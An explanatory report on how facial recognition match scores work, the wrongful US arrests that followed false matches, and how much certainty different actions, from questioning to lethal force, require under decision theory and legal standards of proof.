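# How sure an autonomous system must be of a person's identity before it acts against them

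## What a match score says and what counts as acting on it

Face recognition software compares a face in an image with stored photographs of known people and scores how similar they are. Police use it to look for wanted people in crowds and to identify people in security footage. Shops use it to spot shoplifters, and border posts use it to check travellers against their passports. Fingerprint, iris and voice systems work similarly. Each system reports that a person probably matches a record, and someone may then act against that person as a result.

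Suppose a camera at a railway station picks out a man, and the system behind it reports a match with a wanted person, with a score of 93. An officer has a few seconds to decide whether to stop him. In a more automated station, a barrier might lock by itself or a robot might hold him. A match with this score can be wrong, even though 93 sounds close to certain. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* gives the same figure for the search result behind the wrongful arrest of Robert Dillon. Whether 93 is enough depends on what the number measures and on what the officer or the machine is about to do.

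### How a face becomes a match score

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes three steps in the software's work. The software finds the face, straightens and resizes it, and then uses a neural network, a program that has learned from many labelled photographs, to turn the pixels into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person, whatever the light or expression, and dissimilar templates for photographs of different people. The input image is usually between 112 and 256 pixels on a side, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs, so the software often does not use a mole that would let a human examiner tell two men apart.

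Last, a short piece of code compares two templates. It treats each as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and measures either the distance between the points or the angle between the lines running to them from the origin. For templates *a* and *b*, the cosine of that angle is

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two toy templates might have only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3). Multiplying them term by term and adding gives 24. Each has length 5, so dividing by the product of the lengths gives 24/25, or 0.96. Templates that point in exactly the same direction would give 1. The match score is the result of this calculation, often rescaled. The calculation doesn't account for how many other people look like the man at the station, or how likely he was to be there.

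Developers choose how to rescale the scores. Some use 0 to 1 and others 0 to 100, and the National Academies also found scales of 0 to 19,000 and of 2 to 3, which is why they warn against reading a score as a probability or a "percentage match". Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US standards institute NIST, ran four algorithms on one pair of photographs of John Lennon, taken some years apart. A 2025 algorithm scored the pair at 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm gave a higher score, 0.562, but failed to match the photographs, because about 1 in 500 pairs of different people score at least that high on its scale.

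A match threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. At or above it, the system reports a match. The system's owner chooses it, and Grother describes the choice as a matter of policy. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test by Britain's measurement institute, used a threshold of 55 to sum up how one vendor's product performs. For another vendor, in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), the best thresholds lay between 3052 and 3981. A raw 93 would clear the Corsight threshold easily and come nowhere near Idemia's. (The system that produced Dillon's 93 percent runs Idemia algorithms, so someone had presumably converted a raw score into a percentage before an officer saw it.)

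Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. When the testers raised Corsight's threshold from 45 to 63, false alerts fell from 48 to none, but the share of listed people the system recognized also fell, from 94 to 83 percent.

### Verification, watchlists and database searches

A one-to-one comparison, or verification, checks a person's claim about who they are. For example, a traveller presents a passport, and the software compares its photo with a new picture taken by a camera. A one-to-many search starts with a face and no claimed identity. The operator compares the face with everyone in a database to find a name.

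The size of the database matters because every person in it is another chance of a false match. Let *f* be the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and *N* the number of people in the database. Someone who is not in it will then match at least one person who is with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N

which is close to *N* × *f* as long as that product is small. NIST (2022) gives a fuller version, in which *f* varies with age, sex and country of birth, and points out that not every algorithm follows it. Apple, as Grother notes, claims a false match rate of about 1 in a million for the face lock on its phones, which is a one-to-one comparison. The same rate applied to a watchlist of 1,800 people would flag about 1 innocent passer-by in 560. Against 12 million mugshots, a stranger would match about a dozen people on average.

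Police run one-to-many searches in two main ways. In live recognition, they load a watchlist, a set of reference images of the people they are looking for, and point a camera at a street. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US body that drafts forensic standards, describes how the software makes a template of each passing face and compares it with the watchlist. If no score reaches the threshold, as is the case for most passers-by, the system deletes the face and its template at once. If a score does reach it, the system shows an operator the passer-by's face beside the single best match from the watchlist.

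A search after a crime starts from a still image, often a poor one, and runs against a far larger collection. The Florida database in Dillon's case held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the complaint in ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026). The software returns a list of the highest-scoring images. For its Idemia test, the National Physical Laboratory assumed that these searches return up to 200 candidates, and that searches using an officer's phone photo of someone in the street return up to six.

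In criminal investigations the operator usually sets no threshold, so the algorithm returns a ranked list of candidates whether or not the culprit is in the database. Grother illustrates this with eight candidates whose scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016. A threshold of 3.0 would leave one of them, but without a threshold all eight go to the reviewer. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, all eight are wrong, and the algorithm's false alarm rate is 100 percent.

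Working this way can keep the right person on the list when the photograph is poor. The National Academies describe a search with a heavily blurred photograph among 12 million others, in which one algorithm placed the right man sixteenth and another placed him forty-second. Any threshold strict enough to remove the strangers ranked above him would have removed him too. A detective with no other lead may well want that list. But a high place on it means only that few people in the database scored higher, which is much weaker evidence than a score above a tested threshold. A threshold also helps little if the operator can keep lowering it. In Grother's sketch of a search with Clearview AI, a commercial face search product, the search returns nothing at a threshold of 45 and two leads at an optional second setting of 42.

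### Error rates and the base rate

Two rates describe how well a live system performs, and OSAC illustrates both with invented numbers. The true recognition rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognizes when they pass. If ten of them walk by and it correctly flags seven, the rate is 70 percent. The false alert rate is the share of people *not* on the watchlist for whom the system reports a match, so one alert among 1,000 such people is a rate of 0.1 percent. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), guidance for British police, gives 0.1 percent as the highest false alert rate a force should accept in most deployments.

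The base rate is the share of people checked who are wanted. If 10 wanted people pass the station camera along with 10,000 others, the base rate is about 1 in 1,000. With the rates just given, the system produces 7 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so an alert is right 41 percent of the time. Bayes' rule gives this percentage for any set of rates. On a day when no wanted person comes by, the same equipment at the same setting still produces about ten alerts, all of them wrong. The false alert rate is the share of innocent passers-by who trigger an alert. People often confuse it with the share of alerts that are false, which is 59 percent in the first example.

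So three statements that sound alike are quite different claims:

- "A 93 percent match" reports a match score on one vendor's scale. The ACLU's complaint makes the point with this very number: a 93 percent score does not mean a 93 percent probability that the candidate is the suspect.
- "93 percent accurate" describes a system's record over many people, and it is ambiguous. OSAC calls it incorrect to sum up a live system in one figure. At the station, a system that someone had forgotten to switch on would be "99.9 percent accurate", since it would be right about everyone who is not on the list.
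- "93 percent likely to be this person" is the probability of a correct match, and it depends on the base rate. Suppose "93 percent accurate" meant a true recognition rate of 93 percent. With 10 wanted people in the crowd and a false alert rate of 0.1 percent, an alert would still be right only 48 percent of the time.

The officer at the station needs the probability. What the screen shows is the score.

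### What counts as acting

How high that probability must be depends on the action that follows, because actions differ in how much they harm a misidentified person and how much of that harm can be undone.

| Action | What it does to the wrong person | What anyone can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Record an alert | Links them to a place or a crime | Nearly all, if someone finds the error |
| Approach and ask | Costs a few minutes and some embarrassment | Most of it, with an apology |
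| Stop | Holds them in place, perhaps for a search | Little, though the loss is usually small |
| Detain | Takes hours or months of their life | Their liberty, but not the lost time |
| Restrain | Puts force on their body | The hold itself, but not an injury from it |
| Injure | Causes pain and perhaps lasting damage | Some of it, with treatment |
| Kill | Ends their life | Nothing |

Even recording a match, the mildest way of acting on it, can do harm. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false alert can log someone on the watchlist as present at a place they never visited. Having never been there, that person has no reason to suspect that the record exists. Police rules tend to treat such results as harmless until someone follows them up. In Jacksonville Beach, where the crime in Dillon's case took place, department policy describes search results as "strictly investigative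 leads". But leads are meant to be followed, and the next officer may read one as a finding.

Detention can last hours or more than a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* mentions one person held for 11 hours after a bad match and another jailed for 17 months. Private companies act on matches too. At the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, according to the same account, bad matches led staff to confront customers, ban some of them and search an 11-year-old girl. Killing someone because of a match is so far mostly a future possibility. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that arms makers in China and Russia say they are developing autonomous systems, and that these could include biometric features.

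One action can also lead to another. An officer who means only to ask a question may end up restraining a frightened man who runs. Whoever sets the conditions for a stop therefore has to count some of the harm from the actions listed further down the table.

Whether a person reviews the match before the action also matters. Grother contrasts "investigation", in which a person reviews the candidates, with "lights out" identification, in which the system's answer is used without review, as it would be at the station's locking barrier. OSAC's guidance allows live recognition only with review, and a human operator must decide both who the person is and what to do.

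### Identity, status and liability

Some systems classify what a person is instead of identifying who they are. Grother separates face recognition ("who is in an image") from face analysis ("what about an image"), which includes estimating a person's age. The same distinction separates a face match from software that classifies a figure as armed or as a combatant. Such a classifier has learned a category from examples and has no record of an individual to match. It makes its own kinds of mistake, such as taking a phone for a pistol, so its error rate can't be inferred from tests of a face matcher. Status also changes faster than identity, since the man at the station can put down a gun in a second but will have much the same face next year.

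A correct match cannot by itself establish that a person is liable to harm. In the ethics of force, a person is liable to a harm when something they have done, or the role they have taken on, means that inflicting it does not wrong them. OSAC wants alerts for missing or vulnerable people to look clearly different from alerts for people on a crime watchlist, because an officer who correctly recognizes a missing teenager should be helping her. A wanted man's warrant may have lapsed. A soldier who has surrendered still matches his photograph, but the law of war forbids attacking him.

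When the reason for acting against someone comes from a record, the system must have the right person and the record must still justify the action. If there is a 0.95 probability that a man is the one in the record, and a 0.9 probability that the record still justifies arresting that person, the arrest is justified with probability 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. A better camera or algorithm can raise only the first probability, so it cannot raise the result above 0.9.

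Acting against someone does not always require knowing who they are. A guard who sees a man shooting at passengers may stop him without knowing his name, because what the man is doing justifies it. Certainty about identity matters when the grounds come from a record about a particular person, such as a warrant, a shop's ban or an entry on a target list. If the match is wrong, the record is about someone else, and there may be no grounds for acting against the person who was matched.

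## Wrongful arrests that began with a facial recognition match

US police have wrongly arrested at least 17 people after a facial recognition match, according to cases that lawyers and reporters have made public. In most of these cases, someone tried to confirm the match before the arrest, but the check usually failed because it relied on the same resemblance that had produced the match.

### Counting the known cases

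Published totals vary, and all are lower than 17. A Washington Post investigation had found eight cases by January 2025, according to *Incident 896* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI. The Federation of American Scientists reported "at least nine" as of March 2026. In April, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that represents several of the people arrested, listed fourteen. In June, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gave a total of fifteen.

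Much of the disagreement comes from how slowly cases surface. Kimberlee Williams went to jail in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. The Federation's nine was already too low when it appeared. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in Robert Dillon's lawsuit, dates the first public report of most cases, and by the end of March 2026 at least eleven were public. The fifteenth case is that of Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida had jailed. (Biometric Update calls Dillon the fifteenth, but he was already among the fourteen.)

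Two men not among the ACLU's fifteen bring the total to 17. Miami police jailed Jason Vernau for three days in July 2024 over cheque fraud, according to the AI Incident Database. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio the same year, also over a cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that his lawsuit survived a motion to dismiss in November.

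### Robert Williams, Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft from a watch store more than a year earlier. Michigan State Police had run facial recognition software on a surveillance photo. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the photo was so poor that a person comparing it with Williams's picture would struggle to say whether they show the same man. Digital Trends' *ACLU files complaint against Detroit police for false facial recognition arrest* reports that police then found similarities between the footage and his driver's licence.

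Detroit police put Williams's picture in a photo lineup, and the witness's choice seemed to confirm the match. Police arrested him and held him for about thirty hours. The city later settled his lawsuit for $300,000 without admitting liability, and its police may no longer request a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a lineup.

Detroit police made two other arrests on the ACLU's list, those of Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff. In both cases, a lineup followed the facial recognition search. Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023) reports that after Woodruff sued in 2023, Police Chief James White blamed investigative lapses and not the software.

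### Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma and Maryland

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone posed as account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. Yu and Wessler report that an investigator at the bank sent an image of the thief from security footage to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the image through facial recognition software and replied with the name and photo of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland.

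The bank's investigator told police in Montgomery County that facial recognition software had identified Williams, but not who had run it or how. The investigator wrote to police in the other two counties only that the thief was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case, which made an unknown person's search look like another police department's finding.

Detectives compared the photos themselves and thought the two people looked similar. They then obtained warrants without telling the court about the facial recognition search. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland, although her social media posts carried location tags from Oklahoma. One theft involved a fraudulent cheque made out to a name unconnected with the bank accounts, and they did not investigate that name either.

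In June 2021, Williams accompanied her daughter on a food delivery to a military base in Oklahoma. Guards at the gate ran a routine identity check, found the warrants and detained her. She spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma and then in two Maryland counties, and lost her job. When no charges remained, the jail released her in mid-December with no phone or money, half a continent from home.

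### Robert Dillon, Florida

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, police went to a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, where a man had repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Most public information about the investigation comes from a lawsuit by Dillon, who was wrongly identified as that man. The images of the man were poor, and police had taken them from a computer screen, according to Tampa Bay 28. An investigator at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a facial recognition search and told Scott O'Connell, the Jacksonville Beach officer in charge of the case, that Dillon was a "93% match", according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

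Police then showed a lineup containing Dillon's photo to the restaurant's manager, who picked him. She had not seen the man approach the girl, but she said she recognized him as a regular customer. That remark should have counted heavily against the match, because Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.

Dillon told police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. They had also searched records from roadside licence plate cameras. Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* says that neither of his two vehicles was recorded in the county during the three days around the incident. He might have come in another car, so the plate search could not clear him by itself, but it was consistent with his denial and with the distance. According to the lawsuit, O'Connell's warrant application mentioned none of this.

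Police arrested Dillon at home in August 2024, in front of his wife. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the case, and it took him nearly a year to clear the arrest from his record.

In ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), both Jacksonville agencies decline to comment. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database, answers that its results "are never 'matches'" and that liability lies solely with any officer who makes an arrest because of one. (The complaint as amended in July no longer names Pinellas as a defendant.)

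### Angela Lipps, Tennessee and North Dakota

A woman used a fake identity card in thefts from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota, and security cameras filmed her. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran a facial recognition search with the photo on a fake card instead of the footage. The software returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. West Fargo's detectives decided they lacked the evidence to charge anyone in their own case. They gave her name to Fargo police on request, MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports.

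Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched with the surveillance photos as well as the photo on the fake card. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later explained that the photo on a fake card may not show the person using it. Even a correct match would have established only whose picture was on the card. According to Lipps's complaint, summarized in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), the woman in the footage differed from her in build, facial features and tattoos.

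A Fargo detective asked for a warrant. FindLaw notes that the county prosecutor's office filed for it and a judge approved it, so two further reviews did not stop the arrest. US marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025 outside her home, where she was babysitting a neighbour's children. The match accounts for only part of her time in jail. An unrelated probation matter helped keep her in Tennessee for months, and FindLaw also mentions that she tried to contest extradition. In North Dakota she could not post a $100,000 bond. Bank records showed her making purchases in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and the case against her ended on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home and her car.

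In mid-March 2026 Zibolski was still defending the investigation of Angela Lipps, saying that police did not know "what, if any, her level of involvement is", according to WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*. About a week later he admitted errors. According to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*, other people came to his department's attention when it did submit the surveillance photos for a search.

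Fargo then issued a temporary directive, described in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). It allows only criminal investigators to use facial recognition, requires a commander to approve and track each search, and lets only state or federal bodies run the searches. These rules would have blocked the West Fargo search. They don't specify what a detective must check after a search returns a name, the stage when the case against Lipps could most easily have ended.

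Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### The other arrests

Nine more arrests have some public detail on what police did after the match or what evidence pointed away from the person. The table combines the ACLU's complaint and Yu and Wessler's list with details from the Federation of American Scientists, the AI Incident Database and ID Tech. For Richardson, it also uses a report by Action News Jax.

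| Person and arrest | What followed the match | What pointed away from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | An officer's visual comparison | An alibi miles away; DNA and fingerprint results that police did not wait for |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | A photo lineup | Tattoos covering both arms |
| Christopher Gatlin, St. Louis, 2021 | No corroborating evidence | The search photo was grainy and showed a hooded, partly hidden face |
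| Alonzo Sawyer, Maryland, 2022 | An officer's visual comparison | Evidence that his wife later supplied |
| Randal Quran Reid, Georgia, on a Louisiana warrant, 2022 | A lineup or other visual comparison | He had never been to Louisiana |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | A photo lineup | She was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the footage was not |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky, 2024 | Nothing, according to his lawsuit | He was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque |
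| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | A lineup or other visual comparison | He was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Jalil Richardson, North Carolina, for a Florida car theft | A lineup; two eyewitnesses chose him | He lived in another state, and says nobody checked whether he had been in Florida |

The ACLU's list has three remaining cases besides Vernau's. Police arrested Jason Killinger in Reno in 2023, Javier Lorenzano-Nunez in Phoenix in 2024 and Beau Burgess in Orlando in 2025.

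### Where the checks failed

The most common failure was building a lineup around the person the software had matched. Yu and Wessler count at least seven arrests that followed such a lineup, and Richardson's arrest brings the total to eight of the fifteen in the ACLU's count. Software that searches millions of faces tends to find someone who looks like the suspect, so a witness who picks that person may only be repeating the software's mistake.

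In other cases, a police officer compared the two photos and agreed that they matched. Parks, Sawyer and Kimberlee Williams all went to jail after this kind of comparison. Like the lineups, it tested only whether two people looked alike, and the software had already selected the photo for its resemblance.

Evidence of where the person was doesn't depend on appearance, and it could have helped at least six of the 17: Parks, Reid, Osorio, Dillon, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams. In several of these cases, checking would have taken a detective little effort, since a suspect's home address in a distant state is already a reason to ask how they came to be at the scene. But making the check isn't enough, because police can still go ahead with the arrest, as they did with Dillon after getting the plate reader result.

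Judges could not make up for these failures when police withheld information. Maryland detectives left the facial recognition search out of their warrant applications, so the court had no reason to ask about it. According to Dillon's lawsuit, the application in his case relied on the match and left out the evidence against it.

In all four cases described at length here, someone outside the department that sought the arrest had run the search. The people who decided to seek the arrest knew little about the search or how good the image was. West Fargo's police chief, Pete Nielsen, said the receiving agency was responsible for examining the lead, but Fargo's detectives assumed that West Fargo had used better images than it did.

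### Policies that call a match "only a lead"

Several of these departments already had rules against relying on a match alone. The Jacksonville Beach policy calls search results leads and requires officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination". Florence had a similar policy when its detective arrested Osorio. The Pinellas sheriff says that training for the Florida database requires independent investigation.

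Such rules forbid relying on the match alone, but they do not specify what other evidence is enough. According to the ACLU's complaint, the Jacksonville Beach policy does not specify what corroboration an officer needs before applying for a warrant, or how to build a lineup around someone the software picked. An officer can therefore believe that holding a lineup satisfies the policy. Prosecutors defended the arrest of Richardson, who spent nearly three months in jail, by saying that an 85 percent match and two eyewitnesses had established probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The sheriff's office likewise answered that AI was "not the only tool" behind the identification, according to Action News Jax's *JSO*.

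Police chiefs and the ACLU agree that the investigations were poor but disagree about whether the technology shares the blame. In Detroit, White attributes each arrest to officers who misused a sound tool. The ACLU replies that a match itself misleads the witnesses and officers who are supposed to check it, so the same lapse recurs. The record fits the ACLU's account better, because similar lineups failed in different cities under different chiefs, which is hard to blame on a few careless detectives. But the officers were also at fault, since in many cases an ordinary inquiry would have exposed the false match.

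### Who the known cases involve

When the ACLU responded to Woodruff's lawsuit in 2023, all six people known to have been wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match were Black. By April 2024, according to Biometric Update, six of the seven known were Black. Yu and Wessler say that most of the fourteen people they list are Black. Lipps and Kimberlee Williams are white.

Many algorithms make more errors with Black faces, and the racial pattern of the wrongful arrests is what one would expect if those errors led to arrests. The pattern doesn't prove that link, because it also depends on whom police search for, whose photos are in the database and which departments use the software. Three of the first six wrongful arrests were in Detroit, where most residents are Black.

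### Correct identifications and the missing denominator

Facial recognition also helps police find the right people. The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York police made 2,878 arrests resulting from facial recognition in their first five years of using it. London's Metropolitan Police attributes 100 arrests to searches with fixed cameras, including that of a kidnapping suspect. Police in New Delhi identified almost 3,000 missing children, and a US centre for missing children uses the technology to identify victims of sex trafficking. The benefit to a family that gets a child back is as real as the harm to Lipps. The identifications of children are also better evidence of accuracy than the arrest totals, which do not show how many of those arrested were the right person.

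Dividing one wrongful arrest in New York, that of Trevis Williams in 2025, by 2,878 arrests would give a meaningless error rate of about 0.03 percent. His arrest falls outside the period in which police made the 2,878, and nobody has established how many of those were also mistakes. Arrests are also the wrong denominator for measuring how often a search misleads police, because many searches lead to no arrest. The number of searches nationwide is unknown, and at least 196 agencies had access to the Florida database alone in 2022.

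The number of wrongful arrests is unknown too. Police do not always disclose that they used facial recognition, and a defendant who never learns of the search cannot identify it as the cause of the arrest. The known cases probably also overrepresent people with unusually good evidence of innocence, such as a home in another state or a visible pregnancy. Someone who lived near the crime and was alone at the time would find a false match much harder to disprove.

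Willie Lynch's case is not counted among the 17. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives investigating a fifty-dollar drug sale ran a poor photo through the same Florida database. The software gave the result low confidence, according to the ACLU's complaint, but an analyst sent officers Lynch's photo and criminal history and told them he was the likely culprit. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but the courts did not give him enough access to the system's records to challenge it.

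## How sure to be before each kind of action

The officer at the station could act against the wrong person or let the wanted person walk past. How sure he needs to be before he acts depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

### The required probability

Let *p* be the probability that the match is correct, *A* the cost of acting against the wrong person, and *B* the cost of failing to act against the right one. If the officer acts, he makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the average cost over many such cases is (1 − *p*) × *A*. If he does nothing, the average cost is *p* × *B*. Acting is the better choice when

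p × B > (1 − p) × A

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + B)

The fraction on the right is the required probability. Doubling both harms leaves it unchanged, so setting it only requires judging how bad a wrongful arrest is compared with a missed one.

| Ratio of A to B | Required probability | Wrong people at exactly that level | An action it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 10 in 11 | Approach and ask |
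| 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 | Stop briefly |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 1 in 11 | Detain or restrain for some hours |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 1 in 101 | Jail for months, or use force likely to injure |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,001 | Kill |

The actions in the last column are only examples, and anyone who writes a rule has to justify their own ratios. The percentages at the bottom of the table differ only slightly, but moving from 99 to 99.9 percent removes nine mistakes in ten.

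The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to juries in a 1968 paper, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process". MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on the paper, *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, give his formula as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Di is the disutility, or badness, of convicting an innocent person and Dg that of acquitting a guilty one. This is the same formula with Di in place of *A* and Dg in place of *B*. The badness can include anything a person cares about, such as unfairness, so someone can use the formula without accepting utilitarianism, the view that only total welfare counts. But they must put numbers on harms to different people and compare them.

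William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a court should be at least 10/11, or 91 percent, sure of guilt before it convicts. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, by Dhami and colleagues, notes that theorists usually round this to 90. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, pairs 95 percent certainty with twenty guilty people freed for each innocent person convicted, and 99 percent with a hundred, though the exact figures are 19 and 99. These ratios compare how bad the two mistakes are and don't predict how many guilty people a court will free, which depends on the strength of the evidence in its cases.

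### Estimating the two costs

For a mild action, *A* can be smaller than *B*, which puts the required probability below one half. In the station example, alerts were right 41 percent of the time. By the ratios in the table, that is enough for the officer to walk over and ask a question, but too little for a stop and far too little for an arrest.

The risk that a mild action escalates can greatly change how sure the system must be. Suppose missing a suspect does 1 unit of harm and a brief conversation with the wrong man does 0.1. If one in a hundred such conversations ends in an injury that does 100 units of harm, the average harm of approaching the wrong man rises to 1.1, and the required probability that he is the suspect rises from 9 to 52 percent. A force whose officers often end up in struggles therefore needs better evidence even to start a conversation.

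*B* is what someone loses if police do not act now, so the seriousness of the crime does not settle it. *B* can be small even for a murder suspect if police know where he lives and can arrest him tomorrow. A more serious charge also raises *A*, because it can bring a higher bond, like the one Angela Lipps could not post, or do more damage to a person's reputation. Kaplan expected the right level of certainty to vary with the crime and even with the defendant, which is a reason to doubt that one required probability suits every name on a watchlist.

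### Checking before acting

A jury has to choose between two verdicts. If it is 80 percent sure that a man is guilty, it can't give him 80 percent of the sentence. An officer can usually also choose to find out more before acting.

Suppose the action is an arrest, with *A* at 10 and *B* at 1, and the probability of a correct match is 95 percent. That is above the required 91 percent, and arresting the man at once does beat leaving him alone: the average cost is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, against 0.95. Now suppose that a phone call to his employer could show where he was at the time of the crime. The call costs 0.05 in time and trouble and exposes nine in ten wrong matches. It also carries a 5 percent chance of losing the right man, because he slips away or the employer wrongly vouches for him. If the officer calls first and arrests the man only if the match survives, the average cost has three parts:

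- 0.05 for the call
- 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.05 for wrong people whom the call fails to clear
- 0.95 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0475 for right people who get away

The total is about 0.15, less than a third of the cost of an immediate arrest. In general, if a check costs *c*, exposes a share *d* of wrong matches and loses the right person with probability *e*, it is better to check than to act at once when

c + p × e × B < (1 − p) × d × A

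With the numbers above, an immediate arrest is best only when the match is more than 98.9 percent likely to be correct. Between about 54 and 98.9 percent, the officer should call first. After the call, his confidence in the match must still meet the 91 percent requirement before he makes an arrest.

The philosopher Judith Thomson (1986) makes a similar point in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*. Someone who put chicken in the icebox this morning can reasonably say that it is there now if the listener risks only a wasted walk to the kitchen. If the listener would suffer something terrible by wrongly relying on this, the speaker should get up and look. The speaker must be surer the more the "mistake-loss" (the loss from relying on the claim if it is false) exceeds the "omission-loss" (the loss from not relying on it if it is true).

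Waiting can also be a mistake. If a delay gave the right man an even chance of hurting someone or disappearing, the expected harm from calling first would be about 0.58, and the officer should act at once. But police arrested Robert Williams more than a year after the theft and Dillon nine months after the incident, so another day of checking would have added almost no risk in either case.

Checking first doesn't help if the check is poor. If the call exposed only one wrong match in ten, calling first would have an expected loss of about 0.55, slightly more than arresting the man immediately. A lineup built around someone who closely resembles the culprit may also be a poor check. And if the officer has to hold the man during the call, that is already a stop, which has its own required probability.

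### The legal standards and judges' percentages

US law also asks for more certainty before more serious actions. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) sets out the levels:

- **Reasonable suspicion** allows an officer to stop someone briefly or pat down their outer clothing for a weapon. The officer must be able to point to specific facts, and a hunch is too little. The Supreme Court rejected a stop of two airport travellers who carried similar bags and kept glancing at each other, even though they turned out to have cocaine.
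- **Probable cause** allows an arrest or a search. It means a "fair probability" of criminal activity, which can be less than 50 percent.
- **Proof beyond a reasonable doubt** allows a conviction. Jurors must be firmly convinced of guilt, though not mathematically certain.

Between the last two is preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, which decides most civil cases.

The Supreme Court has said that probable cause cannot be turned into a percentage, but researchers have asked judges to give one. In 1981 McCauliff sent a questionnaire to all federal judges, and 195 completed it. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) asked similar questions of 124 judges, nearly all from state courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

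| Standard | Average, 1981 survey | Average, 2007–2012 survey | Standard deviation, later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30.9% | 42.1% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | 45.5% | 49.7% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 56.0% | 54.4% | 5.4 points |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90.3% | 90.1% | 7.0 points |

Judges largely agree about the standards that apply at trial but disagree widely about those that apply on the street. In McCauliff's survey, the answers for probable cause ran from 10 to 90 percent, and 78 of 166 judges put it below 50 percent. One judge could therefore issue an arrest warrant on a match that another would find insufficient.

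The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a judge's percentage how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt, at 90 percent, implies that convicting an innocent person is about nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, close to Blackstone's ten. Probable cause, at 50 percent, implies that arresting the wrong person is no worse than failing to arrest the right one. That is hard to defend for arrests like those of Lipps and Kimberlee Williams, who spent months in jail, though it might be defensible if an arrest lasted a few hours and mistakes were quickly corrected. The constitutional standards are minimums, and a legislature or a police force can require more. They cover guilt as well as identity, so if there is any doubt about the rest of the case, the identification has to be more certain than the standard.

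Some judges think the percentages do more harm than good. In a 2004 case in Washington, D.C., a robbery victim picked a youth from photographs and rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. There was no other evidence against him, and the appeal court overturned the finding of guilt, partly because an earlier survey had shown that judges want to be more than 70 or 80 percent sure of guilt. The dissenting judge called putting numbers on reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". His criticism was fair in this case, because the majority treated the victim's feeling of certainty as the probability that she was right, much as an officer might misread a match score.

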